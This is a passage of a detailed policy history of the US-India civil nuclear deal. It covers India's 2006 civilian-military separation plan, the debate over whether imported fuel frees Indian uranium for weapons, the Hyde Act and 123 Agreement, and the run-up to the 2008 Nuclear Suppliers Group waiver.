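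Perkovich agreed that the rules should change, and he warned other critics against simply defending them. He noted that no developing country had denounced the offer. He thought many of them resented restrictions on technology more than they resented India's bomb, especially since the recognised nuclear powers had no real intention of disarming. He proposed letting India import fuel for its civilian power stations while keeping the ban on new reactors. This would have relieved the shortage and preserved a benefit for countries that had given up nuclear weapons. But it would not have solved the substitution problem, because imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons whether or not India also bought reactors.

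Just after the joint statement, House negotiators working on an energy bill tried to block nuclear trade with India, but their Senate counterparts refused. At a House hearing on 8 September, members welcomed closer relations with India but complained that nobody had consulted them. Leach said he knew of few colleagues who wanted the specific commitment Bush had made. The committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, asked for a promise that the administration would not go ahead if the NSG failed to agree. Joseph replied that the administration intended to do nothing that would "undercut the effectiveness" of the group, which was less than Hyde had asked for.

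By November India had still not presented a formal plan for separating its civilian and military facilities. Joseph told senators that support in the NSG would depend directly on how many facilities India opened to inspectors and how quickly. He also ruled out safeguards like those of the five recognised nuclear powers. But Indian officials wanted to keep the right to move a facility from the civilian list to the military one.

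## March 2006: which reactors India opened to inspection, and what the rest could produce

Singh promised in July 2005 to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, but did not say which were which. India and the United States agreed on the division in March 2006, when Bush visited Delhi, and Singh presented the separation plan to parliament on 7 March. India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspectors by 2014. The other eight would stay closed to inspectors, along with most of the plants that matter for making bombs.

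### Fourteen reactors open, eight closed

India had to open six of the 14 reactors to inspection anyway. Inspectors already visited the four that American and Canadian companies had supplied, and India's contract with Russia required safeguards on two more that Russia was still building at Kudankulam. India's new offer was the other eight, which it had built itself. The list below combines details from *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) and *The India-US Nuclear Deal and its Implications for Indian Nuclear Capability*, a set of slides by Rajaraman, one of the paper's four co-authors.

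| Reactors | Capacity (megawatts) | Position under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2 | 620 | Already open |
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 2,000 | Open under the Russian contract |
| Rajasthan 3 to 6 | 880 | Open between 2007 and 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 440 | Open in 2012 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 440 | Open in 2014 |
| Tarapur 3 and 4 | 1,080 | Closed |
| Madras 1 and 2 | 390 | Closed |
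| Kaiga 1 to 4 | 880 | Closed |

India therefore split the 16 reactors of its own construction equally by number, but the closed half was larger, at 2,350 megawatts against 1,760.

India also kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants, its two fast breeders (one running, one under construction) and Dhruva, the research reactor that made most of its weapons plutonium. It promised that in 2010 it would shut down CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 test. Its reprocessing plants stayed closed to inspectors too, except one in Tarapur, where existing safeguards would continue. India put nine research facilities and three heavy-water plants on the civilian list but labelled them "safeguards-irrelevant", so listing them did not give inspectors access. India alone would decide how to classify any reactor it built later. In testimony published by CSIS, Einhorn said that India's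 nuclear establishment had insisted on the plan and that Singh backed it.

India excluded from inspection any facility inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if the facility itself did no strategic work. The two Madras reactors, for example, share a site at Kalpakkam with a reprocessing plant and the breeders. Kerr notes that this rule makes it doubtful whether the plan separated civilian from military work.

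All eight reactors closed to inspection would go on supplying electricity to the public. India's plan stated that a power reactor needs a grid connection whether or not it is civilian, so the connection did not affect which reactors India opened to inspection. That is technically fair, since a power reactor generates electricity that needs a grid to carry it, whatever happens to the fuel afterwards. In practice, "military" meant that inspectors could not come in, and the government could run a closed reactor for decades purely as a power station.

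### An inspection agreement with an open list

India's older safeguards agreements each covered particular facilities. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, called the new one an "umbrella agreement", because India could bring further reactors under it without negotiating another agreement.

Communist and other left-wing parties, whose votes kept Singh in office, opposed the nuclear deal. In November 2007 they let his government open talks with the agency, on the understanding that it would show the result to a joint committee before going further. According to Kerr, the government never did. At India's request, the agency sent the draft agreement to its board on 9 July 2008. Four left-wing parties withdrew their support the same day, and the government narrowly won a confidence vote on 22 July. Pakistan and several other board members had strong reservations, but the board approved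 the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

India first gives the agency a list of the facilities it intends to open. It then notifies the agency when each one is ready, and the facility goes onto an annex to the agreement. In October 2009 India submitted 14 facilities for the annex. These did not yet include six of the reactors in the separation plan, which an Indian official said would follow by 2014. Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had said in 2008 that India would class a facility as civilian only if the facility benefited from full cooperation with other countries.

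The preamble caused more argument than the list. It states that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. India did not define these measures, and Kakodkar described them as "unspecified sovereign actions". The preamble also makes support for a strategic fuel reserve an essential basis of India's consent to inspections. Critics thought this language might let India withdraw its reactors from inspection if it tested a weapon and lost its foreign fuel as a result.

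ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that the specific clauses on termination "override any general clauses in the agreement". The US State Department assured Congress that India accepted permanent safeguards for the purposes of its agreement with the United States. American law requires substitute safeguards on American supplies if IAEA safeguards ever lapse.

ElBaradei's reading is probably legally correct, because a preamble normally explains an agreement and does not grant powers. But India had gained from a similar argument before. Carter kept sending fuel to Tarapur partly because India might otherwise have considered itself released from its obligations there. The preamble's vague phrase about corrective measures could be just as useful to India in a future dispute.

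India signed an Additional Protocol in May 2009 and brought it into force in July 2014. As a country outside the NPT, it could choose which measures to accept, and it mainly agreed to report its nuclear exports. It did not accept short-notice visits to undeclared places. Such visits would have had limited value in India because it openly runs plants that inspectors may not enter.

### Where the freed uranium could go

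Critics had warned since 2005 that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. Mian and colleagues, four scientists based in Princeton, Islamabad, Delhi and Bangalore, calculated how much uranium it would free.

They estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes of uranium a year in 2006. The power reactors that ran on Indian uranium used about 430 tonnes at 80 percent of full output, CIRUS and Dhruva used another 35, and enrichment used about 10. To estimate the supply, they assumed that India processed 2,000 tonnes of ore a day for 300 days a year, and that the ore was 0.05 percent uranium. That gives 300 tonnes a year, and the true figure was probably lower because miners had already taken the richest ore. India was covering the gap from an old stockpile, which the four expected to run out by 2007.

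The deal would change this balance by letting India import all the uranium needed by the heavy-water reactors on the civilian list, about 300 tonnes a year. New mines might meanwhile raise India's own production to between 450 and 500 tonnes a year.

| Indian uranium, tonnes a year | 2006, without imports | After 2014, with imports |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for power reactors | 430 | 338 |
| Needed for weapons reactors and enrichment | 45 | about 40 |
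| Mined | under 300 | 450 to 500 |
| Balance | shortfall of at least 175 | surplus of 75 to 125 |

India would need somewhere to use the surplus uranium, because Dhruva takes only about 29 tonnes a year. It could build a second reactor of the same size, which would make another 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, or change how it ran one of the eight power reactors closed to inspection.

Operators making plutonium for weapons have to take the fuel out of the reactor early. The longer fuel stays in, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set off a bomb too soon. In fuel from normal operation of an Indian heavy-water reactor, the plutonium is about 72 percent plutonium-239, which is reactor-grade. If operators replaced the fuel seven times as fast, the share would rise to about 95 percent, which is weapon-grade.

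Run this way, one 220-megawatt reactor would use 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32. It would make up to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for 40 weapons at 5 kilograms each. That is about six times what CIRUS and Dhruva made together. India could cut the extra 190 tonnes of uranium to about 130 by reusing the barely spent fuel in the other seven reactors closed to inspection. The projected uranium surplus would almost cover this, so India could in principle use nearly a whole power reactor to make plutonium for bombs and keep the rest making electricity.

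The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In a July 2006 draft, Mian and colleagues estimated the extra plutonium at only 60 to 100 kilograms a year. Producing the higher amount would require new mines, which local people were resisting over health fears. It would also require refuelling almost around the clock, because a machine takes two or three hours to change a batch of fuel and would have to change seven batches a day.

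K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended what the critics feared. He wrote in December 2005 that India should class as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that they would run on imported uranium and save India's own for weapon-grade plutonium. India followed this advice only in part. The eight reactors it kept closed to inspection must run on Indian uranium, so keeping them closed left less of it for weapons, but it also gave India reactors in which it could use the remaining uranium to make plutonium.

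Mian and colleagues were just as worried about the larger breeder, a 500-megawatt reactor due to open at Kalpakkam in 2010. It would burn reactor-grade plutonium in its core and produce weapon-grade plutonium in the uranium around it. They estimated that it would make about 135 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 25 to 30 weapons. India's Department of Atomic Energy said inspections would hamper research, but Germany and Japan had developed breeders under safeguards. Kakodkar also said India needed to keep the breeder off the civilian list to maintain its nuclear deterrent.

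The breeder is a separate problem from the freed uranium, though, because it runs on plutonium that India could already extract from its own used fuel. As Rajaraman points out, it could therefore make weapon-grade material with or without the deal. In March 2006 the United States gave up the chance to have the breeder inspected.

### Tellis's answer

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the deal would let India increase its production from 6–10 bombs a year to several dozen. Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War*, replied that such warnings wrongly assumed that India wanted as many weapons as it could build and that only a lack of uranium was stopping it.

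Tellis estimated that India was making only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, even though the government had ordered an increase after the 1998 tests. He thought this showed restraint, because India's three reprocessing plants could handle 250 tonnes of used fuel a year and were handling far less. The spare capacity is weaker evidence of restraint than he suggests, because by his own figures the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors used less than 40 tonnes of fuel a year in normal operation. India could not have used that capacity to produce more weapon-grade plutonium unless it also changed how it ran its power reactors.

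Tellis's case on uranium is stronger. The weapons programme needed between 31 and 38 tonnes a year, while the power reactors needed about 478. India had 54,636 tonnes of reasonably assured reserves, or 40,980 after losses in mining and processing. He blamed the uranium shortage on a lack of mines and mills, which he traced to budget decisions in the early 1990s. He said India was already correcting it.

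Tellis then tested an extreme case, in which India made weapon-grade plutonium in a quarter of the core of each of the eight reactors closed to inspection. If it did this for the rest of their 30-year lives, in some cases until 2037, those reactors would need between 19,965 and 29,124 tonnes of uranium. The research reactors would need about 1,000 tonnes more, and the total would be well within India's reserves. The reserves would still be enough if India also had to fuel its civilian heavy-water reactors, which by his tables would need about another 5,500 tonnes.

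Tellis calculated that the eight reactors would produce 12,135 to 13,370 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 2,023 to 2,228 weapons at 6 kilograms each. (His figures for the individual reactors add up to 13,730 kilograms, so the upper total is probably a misprint.) He wanted to show that India could build this many weapons without importing uranium, though he did not expect it to build anywhere near that number.

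Mian and colleagues counted the uranium India could mine in a year, while Tellis counted what it had in the ground. Tellis's figures imply that running all eight reactors as he imagined would take about 800 tonnes of uranium a year, more than twice what India was then mining. India therefore could not have made the 2,000 weapons in his estimate until it opened many more mines. Until then, imports would relieve a real shortage, as the critics said.

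The weapons programme used less than a tenth of the uranium that India needed, and reactor operators had already cut electricity output when fuel ran short. India could therefore have kept making bombs at its existing rate without foreign help, and the deal mattered to the weapons programme mainly if India wanted to make them much faster.

Tellis doubted that it could. In normal operation, the machines on a 220-megawatt reactor refuel two of its 306 fuel channels a day, and even at that pace they often break down. Using the whole core for weapons would require them to work nearly five times as fast, and using a quarter of it would require about two and a half times the normal pace. If India made weapons plutonium at the normal refuelling rate instead, the reactor would generate about 85 percent less electricity. These limits make both Kimball's forecast and Tellis's own figure of 2,000 weapons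 less plausible.

Tellis also rejected the claim that freeing Indian uranium would break the American promise not to help other countries build bombs. By that logic, he argued, selling India oil or cleaner coal technology would break it too, since either would reduce India's need for uranium. The comparison is weak, because imported uranium can replace Indian uranium in the same type of reactor, while oil could replace it only if India changed how it generated electricity.

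### The arsenal twenty years later

India does not publish the size of its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the arsenal grew from 180 warheads in 2025 to 190 in 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). SIPRI also judged for the first time that India had deployed some of its warheads, 12 in all. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

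The usual source for plutonium estimates is the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), the expert group for which Mian and colleagues first wrote their paper. The panel estimates that India had made about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026, give or take 170, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). At 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 140 to 225 warheads. At the 6 kilograms Tellis assumed, the central estimate would be enough for only about 120, so SIPRI's count implies that Indian designers need less plutonium per warhead than he thought.

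In 2006 Mian and colleagues cited an estimate that India had 40 to 50 warheads. Twenty years later it has nearly 200, so it has added about seven a year. They thought India was already making enough plutonium for about that many warheads a year before the deal. The Arms Control Association had warned that the deal would not stop India from expanding its arsenal to 200 or more warheads within several years.

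The estimated plutonium stock has risen by even less, from about 500 kilograms to 730. A single power reactor, run to make weapons plutonium in the way Mian and colleagues described, could have added that much in little more than a year.

This is good evidence against a rapid build-up, but not proof. IPFM's *Countries* page on India attributes all the weapon-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva, so an estimate based on those two reactors would miss any that India had made in a power station closed to inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research group, calculated that at the end of 2014 India had enough weapon-grade plutonium for about 138 weapons (range 110 to 175) and had probably used only about 70 percent of it, which also fits slow growth.

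India announced that it was starting to load the breeder's fuel only in March 2024, fourteen years after the reactor was due to open. Mian and colleagues had expected the breeder to be the largest new source of weapon-grade plutonium outside the power stations, but it produced none in that time.

Tellis has also turned out to be right about reserves. *Uranium in India*, from the Bangalore research institute NIAS, puts the country's uranium resources at about three times an earlier estimate of 60,000 tonnes, though the ore is poor. According to the same paper, India's heavy-water reactors need just under 1,000 tonnes a year, and about half of this goes to reactors under safeguards. India can import that half and has signed contracts to do so, the largest in March 2026, according to Wadhwa (2026). Imports can therefore free more Indian uranium than the 300 tonnes Mian and colleagues expected.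 Several heavy-water reactors are still closed to inspectors, as South Asian Voices (2026) notes, and India can use the freed uranium in those.

Rajaraman doubted from the start that India would take this route. He argued that half a dozen modest bombs dropped on large cities could kill about a million people, so a few dozen in storage would deter any rational government. He blamed Indian officials for giving the impression that India would take it, because they cited national security when they kept the breeder and eight power reactors closed to inspection. The Indian government has evidently decided that it needs more than a few dozen bombs. Still, The Week reports that India is unlikely to make many more warheads than its missiles, aircraft and submarines can carry.

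Much higher figures also circulate, especially in Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traced a claim that India could build 2,000 weapons to a 2014 estimate by the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed, and warned that inflated projections could worsen an arms race. That estimate included 15 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which must account for most of the total. In a later article, Ahmed and Ashraf argue that the growth of India's closed civilian programme, especially after the 2008 exemption, directly enlarged its stock of weapon-usable material.

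They have a point about the material, though not about the number of bombs. Engineers can make a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium, although it is harder to handle and more likely to go off early, and India reportedly used some in one of its 1998 tests. The separation plan slowed the build-up. Mian and colleagues expected plutonium output from the reactors closed to inspectors, nearly all of it reactor-grade, to fall from about 2,000 kilograms in 2007 to 1,250 kilograms annually after 2014, as more reactors opened. But India did not have to open the used fuel it had accumulated to inspection, and that fuel contained about 11.5 tonnes of plutonium in 2006.

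India has since separated an estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium from fuel of this kind. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) does not count this plutonium as directly available for weapons because India uses it as breeder fuel. Inspectors can account for only 0.4 tonnes of India's separated plutonium.

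## 2006 to 2008: the American law, the bilateral agreement and the question of another test

Two days after Singh presented the separation plan to the Indian parliament, the Bush administration sent Congress a draft law to let the president exempt India from parts of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress passed its own version, the Hyde Act, in December 2006. In the summer of 2007 the two governments settled the terms of a 123 Agreement, which American law requires before any significant nuclear trade. Congress had insisted that trade should stop if India tested again, while Singh had told his parliament that India would keep the right to test. The negotiators avoided this conflict by not mentioning tests in the agreement.

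### Three exemptions and seven conditions

Congress named the law after Henry Hyde, the chairman of the House committee that handled it. Under the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2006), the president could make three exemptions for India:

- from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, so that he could conclude a cooperation agreement without full-scope safeguards;
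- from section 128, under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must check for full-scope safeguards before it licenses an export;
- from section 129, which ends exports to a country that tests, for anything India had done before the joint statement of 18 July 2005. This exemption also excused India's continuing work on nuclear weapons.

According to Kerr, Congress would already release the commission from this check by approving an agreement without full-scope safeguards. The second exemption mattered because, without it, section 128 would still have let Congress review one export licence about every 12 months. If Congress had rejected a licence, exports would have stopped for the rest of its two-year term.

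Before using these powers, the president had to determine that seven things had happened:

1. India had produced a credible separation plan and declared its civilian facilities to the IAEA.
2. India and the IAEA had completed every step short of signing a permanent safeguards agreement.
3. They were making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol.
4. India was working actively with the United States towards a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons.
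5. India was supporting efforts to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading.
6. India was securing its nuclear materials and technology, with export controls that matched those of the NSG and the missile technology group.
7. The NSG had agreed by consensus to allow nuclear exports to India.

The first six closely followed the commitments Singh had made in July 2005. The seventh depended on other governments. Hyde had failed to get a firm promise on this in 2005, but the law now contained one.

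None of the conditions limited India's arsenal. Congress made it American policy to seek an early halt to fissile material production by India, Pakistan and China, but it did not require India to stop. It also told the president to report every year on how much uranium India had mined, how much of it had probably gone into weapons, and whether imported uranium had affected the rate at which India made weapons. Members had evidently listened to critics who warned that imports would free India's own uranium for weapons, but they responded only by requiring these reports.

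Congress was stricter about testing. Under section 106 of the Hyde Act, the president's waivers end if he determines that India has exploded another nuclear device.

### The votes and the lobbyists

The House passed its bill by 359 votes to 68 on 26 July 2006, and the Senate followed by 85 to 12 on 16 November. Kerr explains that the Senate was slower partly because its bill also dealt with IAEA inspections inside the United States. Senator Tom Harkin had added an eighth condition, that India must be helping to contain Iran's nuclear programme. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped this as a condition and made it a subject for the president's reports instead. The House approved the final text by 330 to 59, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

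Supporters had not expected such large majorities. In January 2006 Ron Somers, president of the US-India Business Council, told Reuters that his members had begun the most expensive lobbying drive business had ever mounted (The Daily Star, 2006). He gave no budget, so nobody can check the claim. According to Rediff, the council hired Patton Boggs, a Washington law firm whose median rate of $495 an hour was the highest in a trade survey. The Indian government was already paying two other firms more than $1.3 million a year. Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador to India, headed one of them. The US Chamber of Commerce put a retired general in charge of a coalition of companies, think tanks and academics.

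Indian-Americans ran their own campaign, spending heavily on lobbying, political contributions and public relations, according to *Indian-Americans Test Their Clout on Atom Pact*, a news article on CAIR's website. Many of them saw the deal as confirmation that India had become a global power. Kirk (2008) argues in *Indian-Americans and the U.S.–India Nuclear Agreement* that this increasingly professional lobby was critical to the result. Mistry notes in *The India Lobby and the Nuclear Agreement with India* that some observers took the campaign as a sign that Indian-Americans were becoming a leading ethnic lobby.

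The final margins make it hard to credit lobbyists with the outcome. To defeat the bill, opponents would have had to win over 146 of the 359 House members who voted for it. Kirk's argument is more persuasive for the months before the vote, when approval was far from certain and many members had not taken a position. Even then, the lobbyists did not persuade Congress to drop the cut-off after a test.

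Bush signed the law on 18 December, but said in *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy* (Bush 2006) that he would treat two parts of it as advisory. The first was section 103, which contains Congress's statements of policy. He held that the Constitution leaves foreign affairs to the president. The second was a ban on exports that did not comply with NSG guidelines. He thought this ban might give legislative power to an international body. He also reserved the right to withhold some of the information Congress wanted.

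Bush's second objection had little practical effect, since his officials repeatedly promised Congress that they would follow the guidelines. The first had more effect because section 103 includes two policies meant to make a cut-off of American exports harder for India to withstand. Under these policies, the United States should try to stop other suppliers from replacing its exports, and any fuel reserve in India should be of moderate size. Bush did not object to section 106, so the rule on future tests stood.

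### An agreement that never mentions a test

The two governments announced on 27 July 2007 that they had agreed on a text, and the United States published it a week later as *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (U.S. Department of State, 2007). The agreement would run for 40 years and differed noticeably from American law on three points.

| | American law | 123 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
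| Another Indian test | The Hyde Act waivers lapse. Exports stop unless the president finds that stopping them would seriously harm non-proliferation or national security | No mention of tests. Either side may end the agreement on a year's notice and ask for its goods back |
| Fuel supply | No guarantee. A reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements" | Four assurances, including support for a reserve to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime |
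| Reprocessing of American fuel | Needs American consent | Consent in advance, once India has a dedicated plant under safeguards and the two sides have agreed on procedures |

A government that wants to end the agreement must give its reasons and hold consultations. Both sides promised to consider whether the problem arose from "a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. An Indian government that tested after a Pakistani test could cite this passage. But if the United States decides that talks cannot settle the matter, it can stop cooperating before the one-year notice period ends. Kerr concludes that the consultations would not limit its right to do so.

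On fuel, the United States promised to:

- put assurances about supply into the agreement itself;
- help India negotiate a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA;
- support India in building up a strategic reserve;
- if supplies were disrupted anyway, join India in calling together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation* objected that the United States gave no such assurances even to its closest allies. India wanted them because of its experience at Tarapur, and Singh told parliament that the new provisions would prevent a repetition.

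Advance consent to reprocess was also rare. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had given it to only three countries and to Euratom, the European nuclear community. India wanted it because its three-stage plan needed plutonium from used fuel. In return, India agreed to build a new reprocessing plant under safeguards and to use the plutonium only in facilities open to inspection.

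Negotiators took another three years to settle the details of reprocessing, finishing in March 2010. The arrangement covered two new plants, neither of which India had built by early 2011. Either government could suspend it in exceptional circumstances. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian commentator who opposed the deal, argued in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010) that American assurances about using the right to suspend carefully meant little when the right itself was in writing. He added that Washington could withdraw its consent if India conducted another nuclear test.

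### What each legislature heard

Singh presented the agreement to the lower house on 13 August 2007, while members shouted at him almost without a break. He said a future test would be "our sovereign decision" (Singh 2007, *The Prime Minister made a statement regarding Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation*). He also said that nothing in the text would legally constrain a later government, that India's reprocessing rights were permanent, and that it included the American fuel assurances in full.

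Three days later his foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, pointed out that the agreement did not mention testing. In the Embassy of India's *Statement by External Affairs Minister in Parliament relating to the Indo-US bilateral* (2007), he also described the fuel reserve as protection "in case of cessation of cooperation". The same day, an Indian newspaper quoted a State Department spokesman as saying that under the agreement's provisions, an Indian test would end all nuclear cooperation.

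Both governments read too much into the text. The spokesman was wrong about the agreement, which permits the United States to stop cooperating but does not require it to, although American law does. Singh was right that India had not promised to refrain from testing, but a test could still have serious consequences for India. Nicholas Burns, who had led the American negotiations, was more accurate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he said that India kept its rights as a sovereign state and Washington kept its rights under the law.

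The House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted more than that, and in October 2007 it sent the State Department 45 questions. The department answered early in 2008 on the understanding that the committee would not publish the answers. Arms Control Wonk's *State Department Answers on India* (2008) cites the journalist Glenn Kessler's explanation that the secrecy was meant to protect the Indian government. The committee's new chairman, Howard Berman, released the answers in September 2008.

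Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008), in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions Concerning U.S.-Indian Nuclear*, quoted the State Department's main answers to Congress. If India held a nuclear test, the United States could immediately stop all cooperation, including fuel deliveries, and ask for unused fuel back. The fuel assurances covered disruptions that were not India's fault, such as a trade war or an American company's failure to deliver. They were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The department also said the two governments had never discussed how large a fuel reserve would be reasonable.

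*Bush administration’s answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal* (Chellaney, 2008) compares these answers with Singh's speech and accuses the Indian government of denying what it knew. Chellaney had a strong case on fuel. Singh had told parliament that the agreement now contained detailed assurances for the "uninterrupted operation" of India's reactors. It did, but Bush told Congress on 10 September 2008 that these were political commitments and not legally binding. Singh's account of reprocessing was also too optimistic, because Burns had said within days of the text's release that India would need a further agreement before it could reprocess American fuel, and that Congress would be able to review that agreement.

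The State Department said it believed that India shared its understanding of the fuel assurances. Indian leaders' public statements are hard to reconcile with that. Shyam Saran, the former foreign secretary, said in February 2008 that the agreement entitled India to a fuel reserve large enough to last its reactors' lifetimes. In September a Congress Party spokesperson said such a reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped cooperating after a test.

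### Opposition in Delhi

Singh had welcomed the Hyde Act on the day Bush signed it, calling it an important step towards lifting the restrictions on India (Singh 2006, *Excerpts of Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh's intervention in the Lok Sabha*). The left-wing parties that kept him in office saw the act as a threat to India's independence. When Singh presented the 123 Agreement, the Communist member Basudeb Acharia called for it to be renegotiated, attacked the "harmful provisions of the Hyde Act" and led a walkout.

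Acharia could find plenty in the Act to support his argument. Congress had written that a suitable nuclear partner outside the NPT would have a foreign policy "congruent to that of the United States". The Act also made it American policy to secure India's "full and active participation" in efforts to isolate Iran and, if necessary, impose sanctions on it. Neither passage bound India, and Bush had declared the one on Iran advisory. Singh answered that India was too large and important for any power to take away its independence. Prakash Karat, general secretary of the largest Communist party, said the party would not drop its opposition, and Singh said he could not renegotiate the agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *US-India agreement rumbles towards next sticking point*.

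The BJP, now in opposition, was more concerned about the freedom to test. The headline of Dawn's *Singh is lying on nuclear deal says BJP* indicates that it rejected Singh's assurances outright. Its position was awkward, because the party had itself declared the testing moratorium and proposed a similar bargain to Clinton's officials, but its objection had merit. India could abandon a voluntary moratorium whenever it liked, and in 2007 it had little nuclear trade to lose by doing so. Every reactor it built to run on foreign fuel would give it more to lose by testing, whatever the agreement left out.

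When the left withdrew its support in July 2008 over the safeguards agreement, Singh had to seek a vote of confidence in the lower house. He won by 275 votes to 256, after a session that Asia Times Online's *India As A US Hedge Against China* (2008) called chaotic and unruly. If ten of his supporters had voted the other way, the government would have fallen, and the nuclear deal might well have failed too.

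### If India tests again

Suppose some years later India runs an American reactor on American fuel, and several of its own reactors on uranium from France and Russia. It then explodes a nuclear device in Rajasthan and says it is responding to a neighbour's test.

When Congress approved the 123 Agreement in October 2008, it made the agreement subject to the Hyde Act and the Atomic Energy Act (*Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India*, U.S. Congress, 2008). The penalties for another Indian test depend on the president, who must formally determine that India has exploded a device. The Hyde Act sets no deadline for this, though Clinton took only two days to impose sanctions in 1998. After the determination, the Hyde Act waivers lapse and section 129 requires an end to nuclear exports. The Glenn Amendment sanctions also return, because a new test cancels the earlier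 waivers.

Section 129 still lets the president continue fuel exports on non-proliferation or national security grounds, but Congress then has 60 days of session to block his decision. Since 2008, Congress has needed a joint resolution to do so, which the president can veto, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses. In 1980, simple majorities would have been enough to stop Carter's shipment to Tarapur.

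The president might also have to overrule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Carter did. Once the waivers lapse, the commission could decide that it must again check for full-scope safeguards, which India does not have. American law would therefore normally cut India off after a test, but a president who valued India highly enough could prevent that.

Suppose the president decides to enforce the law. Under the 123 Agreement, he gives a year's notice and the two governments start consultations. India argues that its neighbour's test has changed its security. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly", and some Indian officials read the year's notice as a cooling-off period. The State Department holds that the president can give notice and stop cooperation at the same time. The text supports the Americans on the main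 point, since the government that wants to leave decides for itself when talks have failed. India could complain that it had not been properly consulted, but the agreement provides only for negotiation and gives India no court to take the dispute to.

Getting the supplies back would be harder. The United States must ask for them before the year is up, a limit that the Carnegie Endowment found in no other American agreement of this kind. Before removing anything, it must also pay India the market value of the supplies and the cost of removing them. Unused fuel is fairly easy to ship, but used fuel is dangerous to move, and a reactor that has been running for years is radioactive and built into its power station. Congress also insisted on reviewing any transfer of India's used fuel to the United States. A president would therefore probably ask only for the unused fuel.

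Whatever stayed in India would remain under safeguards, because those obligations outlast the agreement. A clause on "corrective measures" also outlasts it. Critics feared India might use that phrase to take reactors out of inspection if it ran short of fuel.

The effect on India's electricity would depend mostly on how much uranium it had in reserve. Mian and colleagues had estimated that the heavy-water reactors on the civilian list would need about 300 tonnes of imported uranium a year. If India had stored only one year's supply, it would soon have to find another seller, cut output or use its own scarce uranium. A 30-year reserve, about 9,000 tonnes, would be enough to run those reactors for the rest of their working lives. The American reactor would be more exposed because it would need enriched fuel.

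The United States has no right under the agreement to reclaim uranium that India bought elsewhere. Congress wanted the president to press other exporters to stop selling after a test, but this was one of the policies Bush had called advisory. The fourth fuel assurance, by contrast, commits the United States to helping India find new suppliers, and the State Department had to explain that it would not apply after a test. If France and Russia kept selling after a test, India would lose its American fuel and any future American reactors but could keep most of its other power stations running.

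## August and September 2008: how 45 exporting governments agreed to exempt India

Under the Hyde Act, American nuclear trade with India could not begin until the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed by consensus to allow it. The group had 45 members in 2008, including Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg, and any one of them could have blocked the waiver. Many members rejected the American terms in August, but two weeks later all 45 accepted a text with only modest changes.

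### Two American drafts

The United States first circulated a draft in March 2006, just before an NSG meeting in Vienna. Thirty delegations spoke there, according to the Arms Control Association (2006). France, Russia and Britain broadly supported the plan, but the others, including Japan and China, asked numerous questions, many of them very critical. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that the group discussed India again at its annual meeting in May but did not agree to take up a decision.

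On 6 August 2008, five days after the IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement, the United States sent a new draft to Germany, which then chaired the group. The draft set weaker conditions for India than the American proposal of 2006, which would have let a government sell to India only while it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its non-proliferation commitments. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, pointed out that the new draft dropped this test, and blamed American deference to Indian demands. Under the new draft, members would simply note India's commitments, allow the trade and keep in touch with each other.

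The Americans also dropped a promise that members would keep striving for full-scope safeguards. That promise appears in a copy of the older text posted online as *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). The Americans added a sentence that said India's "participation" in decisions on future rule changes would help India to apply them. This was a generous offer to a country outside the group. Kimball thought it would effectively give India a veto, but that overstates it, because the sentence gave India no vote.

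### The refusal of 21 and 22 August

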